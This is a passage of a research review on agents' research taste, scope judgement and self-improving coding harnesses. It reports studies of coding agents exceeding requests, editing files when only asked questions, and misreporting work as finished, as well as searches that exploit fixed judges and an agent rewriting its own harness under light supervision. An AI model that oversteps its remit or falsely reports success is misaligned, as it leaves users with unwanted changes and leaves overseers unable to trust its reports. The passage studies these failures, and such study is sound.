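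Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may not need much research taste if they can try many ideas cheaply. This is plausible where there is a trustworthy score for picking out the good ideas afterwards. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reports that automated researchers significantly reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception and flattery. Public benchmarks already measured all ten, but the club has no benchmark for sorting a thousand ideas for its membership program.

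### Choosing the next experiment

Most research consists of small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic studied these decisions in real sessions from January to March 2026, in which its researchers worked with Claude on problems such as a model's poor benchmark score. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether each model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

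Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. This is good evidence that newer models make better suggestions, but it doesn't show that they choose better than researchers do, because Anthropic had selected moments when the human choice was known to be poor.

Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. There, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If *q* is the share of decisions that are detours, and the rest are all strong moves, a model with these success rates would win more than half of all comparisons only if

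$$0.64\,q + 0.20\,(1-q) > 0.5,$$

which means that *q* would have to be above 68%. Researchers would have to go wrong at more than two thirds of their decisions. Many real decisions are neither detours nor strong moves, so this is a rough guide, but it shows how much the choice of moments matters. There is another weakness too. The judge could see where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, which might have led to a dead end of its own.

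The benchmark *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) avoids this problem by running the experiments that models propose. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. Human experts work through the same coding agent, so neither side gains from being better at programming.

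The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a similar one that they didn't use. The researcher has to choose 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The pool consists of raw web pages, including spam and cookie notices, and contains about a hundred times as much German as Zulu. The final model's score counts every language equally. The researcher has to decide how strictly to filter the pages, how many tokens to give each language and whether to repeat the scarce Zulu text. The computing time is enough to test only some of the options.

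Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best human attempt. Every attempt had up to 40 hours on one graphics chip. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model counted as twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost about $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for a person.

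This is the strongest evidence so far that agents can have research taste, at least for choosing experiments. The experts had recent experience at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the field beforehand, but the experts couldn't use AI to plan their experiments.

The models did worse without a score to guide them. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks and tested two older models. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, the drops aren't statistically significant, and the comparison with the experts is unfair to the models because the experts had seen their scores. In almost every run, the models built their own tests to make up for the missing score, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real result poorly.

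An AI judge examined 540 of the models' final entries and found none with an important part that was new to the literature, but it found none among the experts' entries either. A more serious limit is that Jaffe and Sherburn chose all eight problems. Their definition of research taste includes picking interesting problems, and they say TasteVal doesn't measure this.

### A crash, a chart or no change at all

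Choosing a goal requires different information from choosing an experiment. Suppose a volunteer maintains a small library (code that other programs can use) for writing spreadsheet files. The club's program uses it to export the membership list, and about 1,000 people rely on it in various programs. The volunteer tells an agent to improve it.

The agent finds that the library crashes when a cell contains a date before 1900. It could fix this, add a feature for drawing charts or leave the library alone. One way to compare the options is to estimate the net value of each change in hours:

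$$V = T\,(B - m) - b - pL$$

*T* is the number of years people will keep using the library. *B* is the time the change saves them each year, *m* is the yearly upkeep, and *b* is the time needed to write and review the change. The last term covers the risk of a new bug, where *p* is its probability and *L* is the time users would lose to it.

Suppose one user in a hundred runs into the crash each year and loses half an hour, so fixing it would save 5 hours a year. Charts would save 20 people an hour each, or 20 hours a year. A new bug would cost users 200 hours in total, and has a 1% chance of slipping in with the fix and a 5% chance with the charts. Over three years, the estimates are:

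| Hours over three years | Fix the crash | Add charts | Leave it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved for users | 15 | 60 | 0 |
| Writing and review | −2 | −10 | 0 |
| Upkeep | −1.5 | −45 | 0 |
| Risk of a new bug | −2 | −10 | 0 |
| Net value | 9.5 | −5 | 0 |

The agent should fix the crash and then stop. With different users, though, the right choice for the same code could change. If nobody stores dates before 1900, the fix has a value of −5.5 hours and the agent should leave the library alone, whereas a museum that catalogues Victorian photographs might run into the crash every day. If the number of people who want charts rises from 20 to 40, adding charts becomes the best option, with a value of 55 hours.

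The agent can find the crash by reading the code, but it can't learn from the code who has old dates. It could look for complaints, search public programs that use the library or ask users directly. Many users never complain, and some of their programs are private, so even an excellent agent may have to guess. A human maintainer often has to guess too, but may have answered users' emails for years and may remember that the last big feature took every weekend for a month.

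Cheap agents can also make more features worth adding by reducing upkeep. If they cut the upkeep of the charts from 15 hours a year to 5, adding the charts would be worth 25 hours. An agent that adds more features than a human maintainer would isn't necessarily showing poor judgement. But its estimate of the upkeep has to be right, and users still have to deal with any new bugs.

### Judging which projects are worthwhile

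In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that "large performance gaps persist" when Claude has to choose goals in both engineering and research. Its evidence is mostly indirect. It quotes an employee who thinks people's advantage is in "seeing the bigger picture", but it has no test of goal choice comparable to its speed test. The closest result is the 20% success rate against researchers' strong moves, which were choices of a next step in a project already under way. Anthropic also says its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue, so deciding what to drop has become more important.

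*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a different benchmark from TasteVal, tested something closer to choosing goals. Models were given pairs of proposals for AI safety research and predicted which one experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Other researchers agreed on an estimated 77%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as chance, although both were among the best models at agentic tasks.

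Baig and colleagues had to work hard to find pairs of proposals with a reasonably clear answer. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their agreement with each other was only 53%, so even experts evidently find it difficult to judge a project before it has been done. The benchmark therefore uses preferences that the researchers stated with strong confidence after discussion, and only pairs whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

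This also makes the models' low scores harder to interpret. The benchmark measures agreement with researchers, and nobody ran the projects to see which succeeded, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might occasionally be right. The margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to show that Fable 5 trails the researchers but too large to rank the models reliably. Fable 5 did better, scoring 69%, when the two proposals addressed different questions.

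So models can be excellent at choosing experiments when they can see a score, yet mediocre at predicting which projects experts would value. Neither result supports an overall verdict on whether AI "has taste".

### Doing more than anyone asked

Ordinary coding sessions offer another way to study scope judgement, because users often object when an agent does too much. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. An AI system searched them for episodes in which the user corrected the agent or complained, and found 16,118. Several kinds of fault bear on scope, and one episode could involve more than one of them:

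- In 10.2% of the episodes, the agent went beyond the request on its own initiative.
- In 11.6%, it misdiagnosed the technical problem.
- In 22.6%, it misreported its own work, typically by claiming too early that it had succeeded or finished.

Some agents treated a question as permission to change the code. Others added infrastructure that nobody had requested. One user wanted a small database change to allow one column to be empty, and the agent expanded it into a full procedure for restructuring the database.

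These percentages are shares of the complaints, not of all sessions. They exclude needless changes that users didn't notice or deleted without complaining. They also cover models that are now old, and the overall rate of such episodes fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, the share involving overreach shrank, while the share involving false or premature reports grew.

The way these episodes ended is more worrying for unsupervised work. Most sessions don't show how the problem was resolved, but in those that do, the agent corrected itself without an objection 3% of the time and after the user pushed back 91% of the time. A swarm left alone with "make this better" would get no such objections, and it would also lack the limits that the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues set before a run.

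More recent tests measure overreach directly. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real coding sessions and had an AI system continue them in the user's role, asking only questions, such as why some code was slow. Kimi K3 edited, created or deleted files in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek replied that the change was fully feasible and that it had already made it.

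Some of this is harmless. A person who checked ten of the verdicts disagreed with three in which the agent had edited only comments or documents. Lim and Neo also tested two other situations designed to tempt the agents to exceed their authority. Across all three situations, about seven in ten runs received the lowest possible score for overreach, so serious overreach was uncommon even in these sessions.

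Other benchmarks report higher rates. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59% of cases on coding tasks, and unrequested test or draft files in up to 79% of runs on system tasks. Both figures are maximums, not averages, and an extra draft file is much easier to remove than an extra feature. But the agents still appeared to complete their tasks, so an ordinary test of the finished work would have missed the problem.

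An agent's restraint can also depend on a single sentence in its prompt. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) warns that when a prompt lists what the agent may do, the test measures how well the agent reads instructions rather than how well it judges what is allowed. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that on a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks, removing this list raised the rate of unrequested actions in Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agent had apparently followed the stated limits without working out its own.

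An instruction as open as "make this better" permits almost anything, so adding a new feature wouldn't count as overreach. But the same readiness to act could still lead an agent to add charts to the spreadsheet library that aren't worth the work they require.

Far fewer studies count shallow repairs, which remove a symptom but leave its cause in place. For example, the agent could stop the spreadsheet crash by writing an empty cell whenever it meets a date before 1900, but the museum would lose those dates. The nearest figure is the 11.6% of episodes with a wrong diagnosis. Tang and colleagues most often attributed these to acting too soon, as when an agent blamed stored temporary files for a build failure that came from one source file. They didn't separately count repairs that only hid a fault, or features that worked but weren't worth keeping.

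### Stopping too early or too late

An agent can stop too early because it overlooks remaining work. Better instructions sometimes fix this, as Lyu and colleagues found when GPT-5.6 Sol stopped too soon while rebuilding a database tool. But the rebuilt tool could be compared with the original to find what was missing. An agent given a vague request to improve a program that already works has no complete version to compare it with.

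Agents can also stop too late, and this becomes more likely as they produce more ideas. Suppose an agent lists 20 possible changes to the library, all of them worth nothing. It estimates the value of each, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 hours. The best-looking change will then appear to be worth about 19 hours on average. If a swarm lists 1,000 such changes, that average rises to about 32 hours. An agent that keeps going as long as any change looks worthwhile may therefore never stop.

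Experience with earlier changes can correct for this. Suppose such changes have had an average value μ with a standard deviation τ, and the agent's estimates have an error of σ. If both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of a change that appears to be worth *x* is

$$\hat V = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(x - \mu).$$

If earlier changes lost their users 5 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 5 hours, and the error in the agent's estimates has a standard deviation of 10 hours, then a change that the agent estimates will save 19 hours has an expected loss of 0.2 hours. The agent should leave the program alone, but it can only work this out if somebody has recorded how useful the earlier changes turned out to be.

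Jaffe and Sherburn saw experts use a simpler version of this correction. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. It also tended to combine several training runs in one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through unless there was a bug.

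Part of this may be habit rather than inability. In one variant of the test, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting for results. It then often wrote down what it expected to happen and what would make it abandon an experiment. Its efficiency was 1.38 times that of the ordinary version, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the change may not have improved efficiency.

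Even in that variant, the model decided only when to abandon an experiment, and the project ended when the computing budget ran out. An agent's ability to recognize that a program needs no further work is harder to test, because most coding benchmarks give the agent something to fix or build. An agent that correctly left the spreadsheet library unchanged would score zero on them.

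## What happens when agents rewrite their own code?

An agent's harness is a program, so an agent that can edit code can edit its own harness. Since 2025, several research groups have let agents do this, sometimes for weeks, and the agents have become much better at coding tests. None of the groups retrained the model, and the agents changed only their harnesses.

In most of these experiments, people had also defined improvement as a higher score on a benchmark. An agent could therefore try a change and see whether the score went up, which is much easier than working out what "make it better" means.

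### An archive of agents

Most of these systems use some version of the same loop. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the 2025 system that tests changes to itself on coding tasks, one round goes like this:

| Step | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a parent | The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring high scores and agents with few children | People wrote the rule |
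| 2. Propose a change | The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and suggests a new feature | The agent |
| 3. Make the change | The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes the child | The agent |
| 4. Score the child | The child attempts 10 coding tasks, then more if it does well | People chose the tasks |
| 5. Store the child | The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code | People wrote the rule |
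| 6. Repeat | The next round begins with the larger archive | People set the number of rounds |

Suppose an agent can edit a file only by rewriting the whole file, and it breaks a long file this way during a test. When the agent becomes a parent, it reads the log of that failure, proposes a tool that replaces only the faulty passage, and adds the tool to a copy of its code. The Darwin Gödel Machine did make this change. It also had its agents attempt a task several times and used another model to pick the best attempt.

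The archive lets the search return to an older agent when a series of changes turns out badly, or continue from an agent that has become temporarily worse. Two of the changes that led to the best agent on one benchmark lowered the score at first.

The agents could not alter the archive, the rule for choosing parents or the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could retrain its own model, but they left this out because of the cost and complexity.

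### Two experiments from 2025

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, used a simpler rule for choosing a parent, under which the best agent so far makes the next change. They defined "best" with a formula that combines the share of tasks solved, *p*, with the average cost *c* in dollars and the average time *t* in seconds:

$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1 - \min\left(1, \tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

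An agent that solves 50% of its tasks at $2 and 120 seconds each scores 0.60. One that solves 60% at $4 and 210 seconds each scores 0.525, so the less capable agent becomes the parent. Someone who cared only about correct code would choose the other agent. The researchers set this trade-off between correctness, cost and time before the run began.

The run produced 15 new versions and cost about $7,000. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, the score rose from 17% to 53%. The agents ran mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout, so the gain came from changes to the harness. Progress was uneven, with version 9 scoring 47%, version 13 falling to 27%, and version 14 reaching 53%. On a set of contest-style programming problems, the score rose only from 65% to 71%, a difference of three problems out of 50.

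Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) puts the cost of such searches at more than $22,000. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of 225 exercises in six programming languages, the agents solved the exercises with OpenAI's o3-mini, and the score on the full set rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

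Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which of them mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from the 50 tasks that the search itself used:

| Version of the system | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent always makes the next change | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The newest working agent makes the next change, with no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

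The second row is relevant to recursive self-improvement, which requires each improvement to make a system better at producing the next. When the original agent had to make every change, the search still found better agents, but progress soon slowed and the final score on SWE-bench Verified was 11 points lower than the complete system's. In the complete system, 51% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing. The improved agents were therefore better at improving agents, at least in that they broke fewer of them. This is some evidence of a recursive effect, although Zhang and colleagues did not show that progress sped up.

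### A good score and a good ancestor

Both systems are built on the assumption that an agent that is good at coding tasks is also good at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing the measure each system uses to choose parents with the best score the parents' descendants later reached. The correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because each score came from a limited number of tasks.

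Suppose agent A solves 30 of 50 tasks and agent B solves 24. A search that goes by their own scores would prefer A as a parent. Each of them then produces two children:

| | Own result | First child | Second child | Whole family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 30 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 81 of 150 (54%) |
| Agent B | 24 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 90 of 150 (60%) |

B was the better ancestor. Perhaps A had added a trick that helped with a few particular tasks, while B had reorganised its code so that later changes were easier to make. The Huxley–Gödel Machine would now favour B, because it judges a parent by the pooled results of its whole family:

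$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\sum_{a' \in C(a)} s(a')}{\sum_{a' \in C(a)} \left[s(a') + f(a')\right]}$$

*C*(*a*) is agent *a* and all its descendants, and *s* and *f* are the numbers of tasks each one solved and failed. CMP stands for "clade metaproductivity", since biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a clade. The system adds some randomness when it chooses a family, so that families with few results so far also get a chance, even if they don't have the highest CMP.

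Pooling also gives a steadier estimate, because it uses 150 results instead of 50. It can't help with a new agent, which has no descendants and so has only its own score.

The pooled measure correlated with later success at 0.78 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues also proved that a system with access to the true value of this measure could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof relies on several simplifying assumptions, including that only the final agent's score matters.

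In a direct comparison on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the new method solved 34 (56.7%), the Darwin Gödel Machine 32 (53.3%) and the method of Robeyns and colleagues 30 (50.0%). These differences are so small that the ranking could easily be due to chance. The saving in computing time is more convincing, as the new method used 517 processor hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231.

A longer search used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4% with GPT-5 mini. Wang and colleagues then tried the final agent on 207 tasks that the search had never used. It solved 40.1% of them, while the starting agent solved 34.8%. SWE-agent, a well-known harness designed by human experts, solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer than the final agent. By this measure, the search produced a harness about as good as the one designed by experts.

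### How luck can look like progress

A search that tries many agents and keeps the one with the best score will partly select for luck. Suppose 100 agents are equally good and each has a 50% chance of solving any task. If every agent attempts 50 tasks, the standard deviation of their scores is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.071,$$

or about 7 percentage points. With 100 draws from a normal distribution, the largest lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average. The best score will therefore be around

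$$0.50 + 2.51 \times 0.071 \approx 0.68.$$

The winner appears to have improved by 18 points but is no better than the others. The same effect made worthless changes to the spreadsheet library look useful when an agent listed enough of them.

The size of the illusion depends on the number of agents and the number of tasks. For agents whose true ability is 50%, the best score will on average be about:

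| Agents tried | 50 tasks each | 200 tasks each | 500 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 55% | 53% |
| 100 | 68% | 59% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 61% | 57% |

A plot of the best score so far would climb quickly at first and then more slowly even if no agent had improved, so the first column could easily be mistaken for a learning curve.

The calculation treats every task as a coin toss. A real agent may solve some tasks every time and others never, so its score varies less by chance. If only 10 of the 50 tasks were toss-ups, and the agents always solved 20 of the others and always failed the remaining 20, the best of 100 scores would be about 58%. A search on a fixed set of tasks can also find changes that help with those tasks but are useless elsewhere.

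Researchers can fix both problems by testing the winner on held-out tasks, which play no part in the search. In the example with 100 equal agents, the winner would score 50% on average on these new tasks. The test also has to be fairly large. With 50 new tasks, the winner could still score anywhere from about 36% to 64% by chance, but with 500 the range narrows to roughly 46% to 54%. Researchers also have to choose the winner before running the test. If they try all 100 agents on the new tasks and report the highest score, chance will inflate that score again.

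On the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided its search, the Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 14% to 38%, a gain of 24 points, but on the full benchmark it gained only 16.5 points. Even this figure is probably too high, because the full benchmark includes those 50 tasks. If the final agent again solved 38% of those 50, it solved only about 29% of the other 175. That is still about twice the starting score of about 14%, so a large part of the improvement carried over to tasks that had not guided the search.

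Chance may partly explain the uneven scores in the experiment by Robeyns and colleagues, since two versions of equal ability will often differ by 10 points on a set of 50 tasks. Luck is unlikely to account for the whole rise from 17% to 53%, but it may well account for some of it. The experiment had no separate set of SWE-bench tasks to measure how much.

A search can also include some protection against misleading scores. The Huxley–Gödel Machine picks its final agent by a cautious estimate of ability, a low percentile of the range consistent with the agent's results. Suppose one agent has solved all three of its tasks and another has solved 40 of 50. The first has the higher raw score, but its estimated ability at the 5th percentile is only 47%, compared with about 69% for the second. This keeps an agent from being picked because of a few lucky tasks, but a held-out test is still needed.

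### Better evidence for each change

The 2025 systems usually based each change on the record of one failed task, which may not show what went wrong. Suppose a task needs a harness that can search files, edit them, run tests and remember earlier steps. If an agent fails the task, any of the four could be the cause. If it also fails a second task that has only editing in common with the first, editing becomes the most likely cause.

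*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent compare its attempts at two different tasks, or its own failed attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task. In the second case, the agent works out what the other did differently and adapts the idea to its own harness instead of copying the code. Both comparisons use test runs that the search has already completed.

With the small model Qwen3.6-35B, this raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The final harness then scored 96.9% with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A harness can evidently make a large difference to a weak model, but the benchmark's tests still determine whether an agent has solved a task.

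Fu and colleagues tried to make the judging cheaper. Their system, called SIFT, shows a language model the code of two harnesses and asks which one is better. The judge never sees the benchmark tasks or the results. Each new harness faces up to ten of the strongest existing ones, and a standard statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the wins and losses into a strength θ for each harness. The probability that harness *i* beats harness *j* is

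$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j},$$

so a harness with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 three times out of four.

Ten such comparisons cost about $0.44, while running a new agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6. The search can therefore start on the next change before the slow test results arrive. With o3-mini, SIFT reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark after 30 rounds, for $150 and in less than five hours. Three more runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. All four beat the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30.7%, though SIFT used a somewhat stronger model to write the changes.

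The judge's opinion only helps decide where to search. The scores that guide the search still come from a fixed set of 50 tasks, and they were too high here as well. In a run with a different model, the best agent scored 38% on those tasks but 31.1% on the full benchmark.

### Judges that improve along with the agents

For some work, such as writing scientific papers, nobody has a program that can check the quality of the result, so the agent needs a judge. If the judge is fixed, the agent may learn to exploit its faults. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the judges improve along with the agents during the search.

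The system divides the search into periods and uses one judge to grade all the agents' work in each period, so that the grades are comparable. Meanwhile, the search produces new versions of the judge and tests them on examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, the judge that did best on these examples takes over. The system then deletes every grade that depended on the old judge, because the two judges may apply different standards.

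The examples with known answers limit how far the judges can drift. If the system measures each judge's accuracy on these examples to within η, a new judge can be at most 2η less accurate than the one it replaces. For instance, with an error of up to 3 points, a judge measured at 80% might really be at 77% and replace one measured at 79% that is really at 82%. People still supply the examples and the scoring code, and decide how to divide the data.

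Adding a reviewer also helped in coding, even though code can be tested. Iacob and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, and evolved a code reviewer alongside the programmer. The resulting agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a search with fixed evaluation. These figures are more trustworthy than most of the earlier ones because the agents learned from one set of tasks, the system selected agents on another, and the final scores come from a third set not used in the search.

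The results for scientific papers are harder to interpret. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers by the best evolved writer and 21.8% of those by a writer from a search with a fixed reviewer. But the reviewers disagreed about the higher-scoring writer's papers, with one accepting 5% of them and another 86%. No human reviewer read any of the papers, so the experiment shows that the writer got better at getting papers accepted by AI reviewers, but not whether the papers improved.

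One of the fixed reviewers also accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. Epoch AI found that models similarly prefer their own work. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded its successors for rejecting them. The new reviewer accepted papers by people and by AI at similar rates. But nobody had established that the rejected papers were bad, and equal rates are only fair if the two groups are equally good.

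The evolved math agent's lead also depended on the judge. Its proofs averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed system. But one of the three graders came from the same search as the agent. Without that grader, the evolved agent averaged 4.03 and the hand-designed system averaged 4.08.

### Improvement without a score

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, November 2026) presents ELITE, a system that decides which changes to keep by reading the code, without using any benchmark results in the search.

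In each round, the current agent examines its own source code for weaknesses and proposes several improvements. The system builds each one separately from the same parent. Suppose one child gets a tool for editing single lines, another gets a different tool for editing single lines, and a third always runs the tests before it reports success. The model compares these versions, identifies the overlap between the first two, and writes a new agent with one editing tool and the testing step. The system never tests the children on coding tasks.

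The new agent replaces its parent if it passes a set of automatic checks. The checks confirm that the program runs, has the required connections to its tools and changes only what it is allowed to change, but they don't measure how well the agent programs.

On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark than SWE-bench Verified, ELITE raised the score from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley–Gödel Machine 88.3%, which is one or two more tasks solved, but they took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long as ELITE, respectively. The comparison may even favor the older methods, because they select agents by their performance on benchmark tasks, while ELITE did not use its scores in its search.

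This is good evidence against the strong form of the claim that agents can't improve software without human judgement. The agents chose the changes themselves, had no score to follow, and ended up with a much better program. But they still relied on automatic checks as a standard, and performance collapsed when the researchers removed them. People had also written the procedure for comparing changes and the instructions on what to look for.

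The task also suits the agents because a language model's training data probably contains a lot of writing about coding agents and the tools and habits that help them. The model can therefore make a reasonable guess about whether a line editor is worth having. Its training doesn't help it guess whether the sports club's members would welcome payment reminders.

### A harness in daily use

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Hope that, unlike the agents in these experiments, has to serve people while it changes. Hope has been running since February 2026. It talks to people by email, on Telegram and through five other channels, and keeps rewriting its own harness. People can complain or make suggestions, but Hope decides what to change. Other models review its code changes before they take effect.

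After people noticed that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, Hope traced the fault and added a check that blocks duplicates. In another case, Hope itself found that its longer self-reviews kept failing because they contained more text than the model could take in, so it wrote a new method for choosing which files to include.

By August, Hope had been running for 161 days and had spent $110,600 on models, or nearly $700 a day. Its operators can assign it tasks, control its spending limit, and stop it with a command it can't intercept. But Hope chooses which changes to make to its own harness, which makes it one of the least supervised examples of agents improving software.

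It is much less clear how far Hope has improved. Other versions of Ouroboros have done very well on benchmarks, including 87% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult tasks for agents that work by typing commands. Those versions were frozen copies from a separate line of development, so their scores can't show whether 161 days of changes made Hope better. The two repairs were sensible, but two examples are too few to judge the many other changes by. People's complaints also gave Hope some of the outside feedback that Luu found necessary in loops that maintain software.

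### Why the gains level off

Most of these searches make quick progress and then slow down. One reason is simple arithmetic. If *V* is a measure of quality that can't exceed *B*, the starting value is *V*₀, and the gain in round *t* is η*ₜ*, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le B - V_0.$$

An agent that starts at 20% on a benchmark can gain 10 points at most eight times, because the score can't exceed 100%. Its score would therefore have to level off even if its ability kept growing.

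Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, use this reasoning to ask when an agent that revises its own work must run out of improvements. They conclude that the gains must shrink towards zero if the set of changes the agent can reach stays fixed, but may continue if that set grows, although growth alone doesn't guarantee this.

An agent could become more capable even if its model never changes. Suppose it can't tell whether its repairs work because the program's tests interfere with one another. It writes a small script that runs each test separately and keeps the script in its harness. It can then make repairs it previously couldn't check. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect a frozen model to limit progress eventually, but they argue that a series of new tools could sustain progress for some time first. They therefore want safety checks to cover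 changes to the harness as well as new models.

The researchers' own data can't confirm this explanation. In one experiment, Claude models had four attempts at each of 55 repairs, and the gain from each extra attempt shrank towards zero. But the tasks still unsolved after each round were also fewer and harder. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed fell steadily from one saved change to the next. The same decline appeared in 9,395 sessions by human programmers from before AI tools existed. The researchers acknowledge that the pattern therefore doesn't show that a fixed set of changes is the cause.

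The Red Queen experiment offers some evidence about the cause. Both searches used the same frozen model, but the one with fixed evaluation stopped finding better programmers, while the one with an evolving reviewer kept improving. The first search had therefore stopped before it reached the model's limit, so something about how it looked for changes or judged them must have held it back.

Other results do suggest a ceiling set by the model. GPT-6 Astra can spend more or less effort on reasoning, and the evolved harness helped much less when the model reasoned for longer:

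| Reasoning effort | Astra with a standard harness | Astra with the evolved harness | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 82.1% | 13.3 |
| Medium | 76.8% | 85.7% | 8.9 |
| High | 83.0% | 85.7% | 2.7 |

The search used low effort, so the harness may suit that setting best. But Robeyns and colleagues saw something similar in 2025 when they applied their self-improving agent to mathematics and science questions. The agent's reasoning model already scored 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself, and changing the harness improved the scores only slightly. They suspect that some of the added instructions interrupted the model's reasoning.

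Harnesses also vary in how well they work with a new model, because some changes help almost any model and others only make up for the weaknesses of a particular one. The harness that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed for SWE-bench raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, from 19.0% to 59.5%. The harness it developed for Polyglot more than doubled o3-mini's score but raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

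Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose, but have not run, an experiment that could separate these explanations. Researchers would keep the model fixed, add one new capability to the harness at a time, and measure both the gain from each round of revision and the number of tasks the agent can solve at least once in many attempts. If new tools repeatedly brought more tasks within reach, the earlier levelling off would be due more to the harness than to the model.

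## What would a benchmark of unsupervised software improvement have to show?

A benchmark of unsupervised software improvement would have to test whether agents told only to "make this better" make good decisions about what to improve. Most of the agents that rewrote their own harnesses used a benchmark score as their guide, so they got better at whatever that benchmark measured. Other benchmarks now have agents do week-long tasks, build new agents or choose training data for a model, but people have still decided in advance what should improve.

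### Time horizons

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task that an agent can complete with a given reliability. The length is the time a skilled person needs, however long the agent takes. METR timed contractors on most of its tasks, ran each agent six times on every task and fitted a curve to the results, which amounts to

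$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

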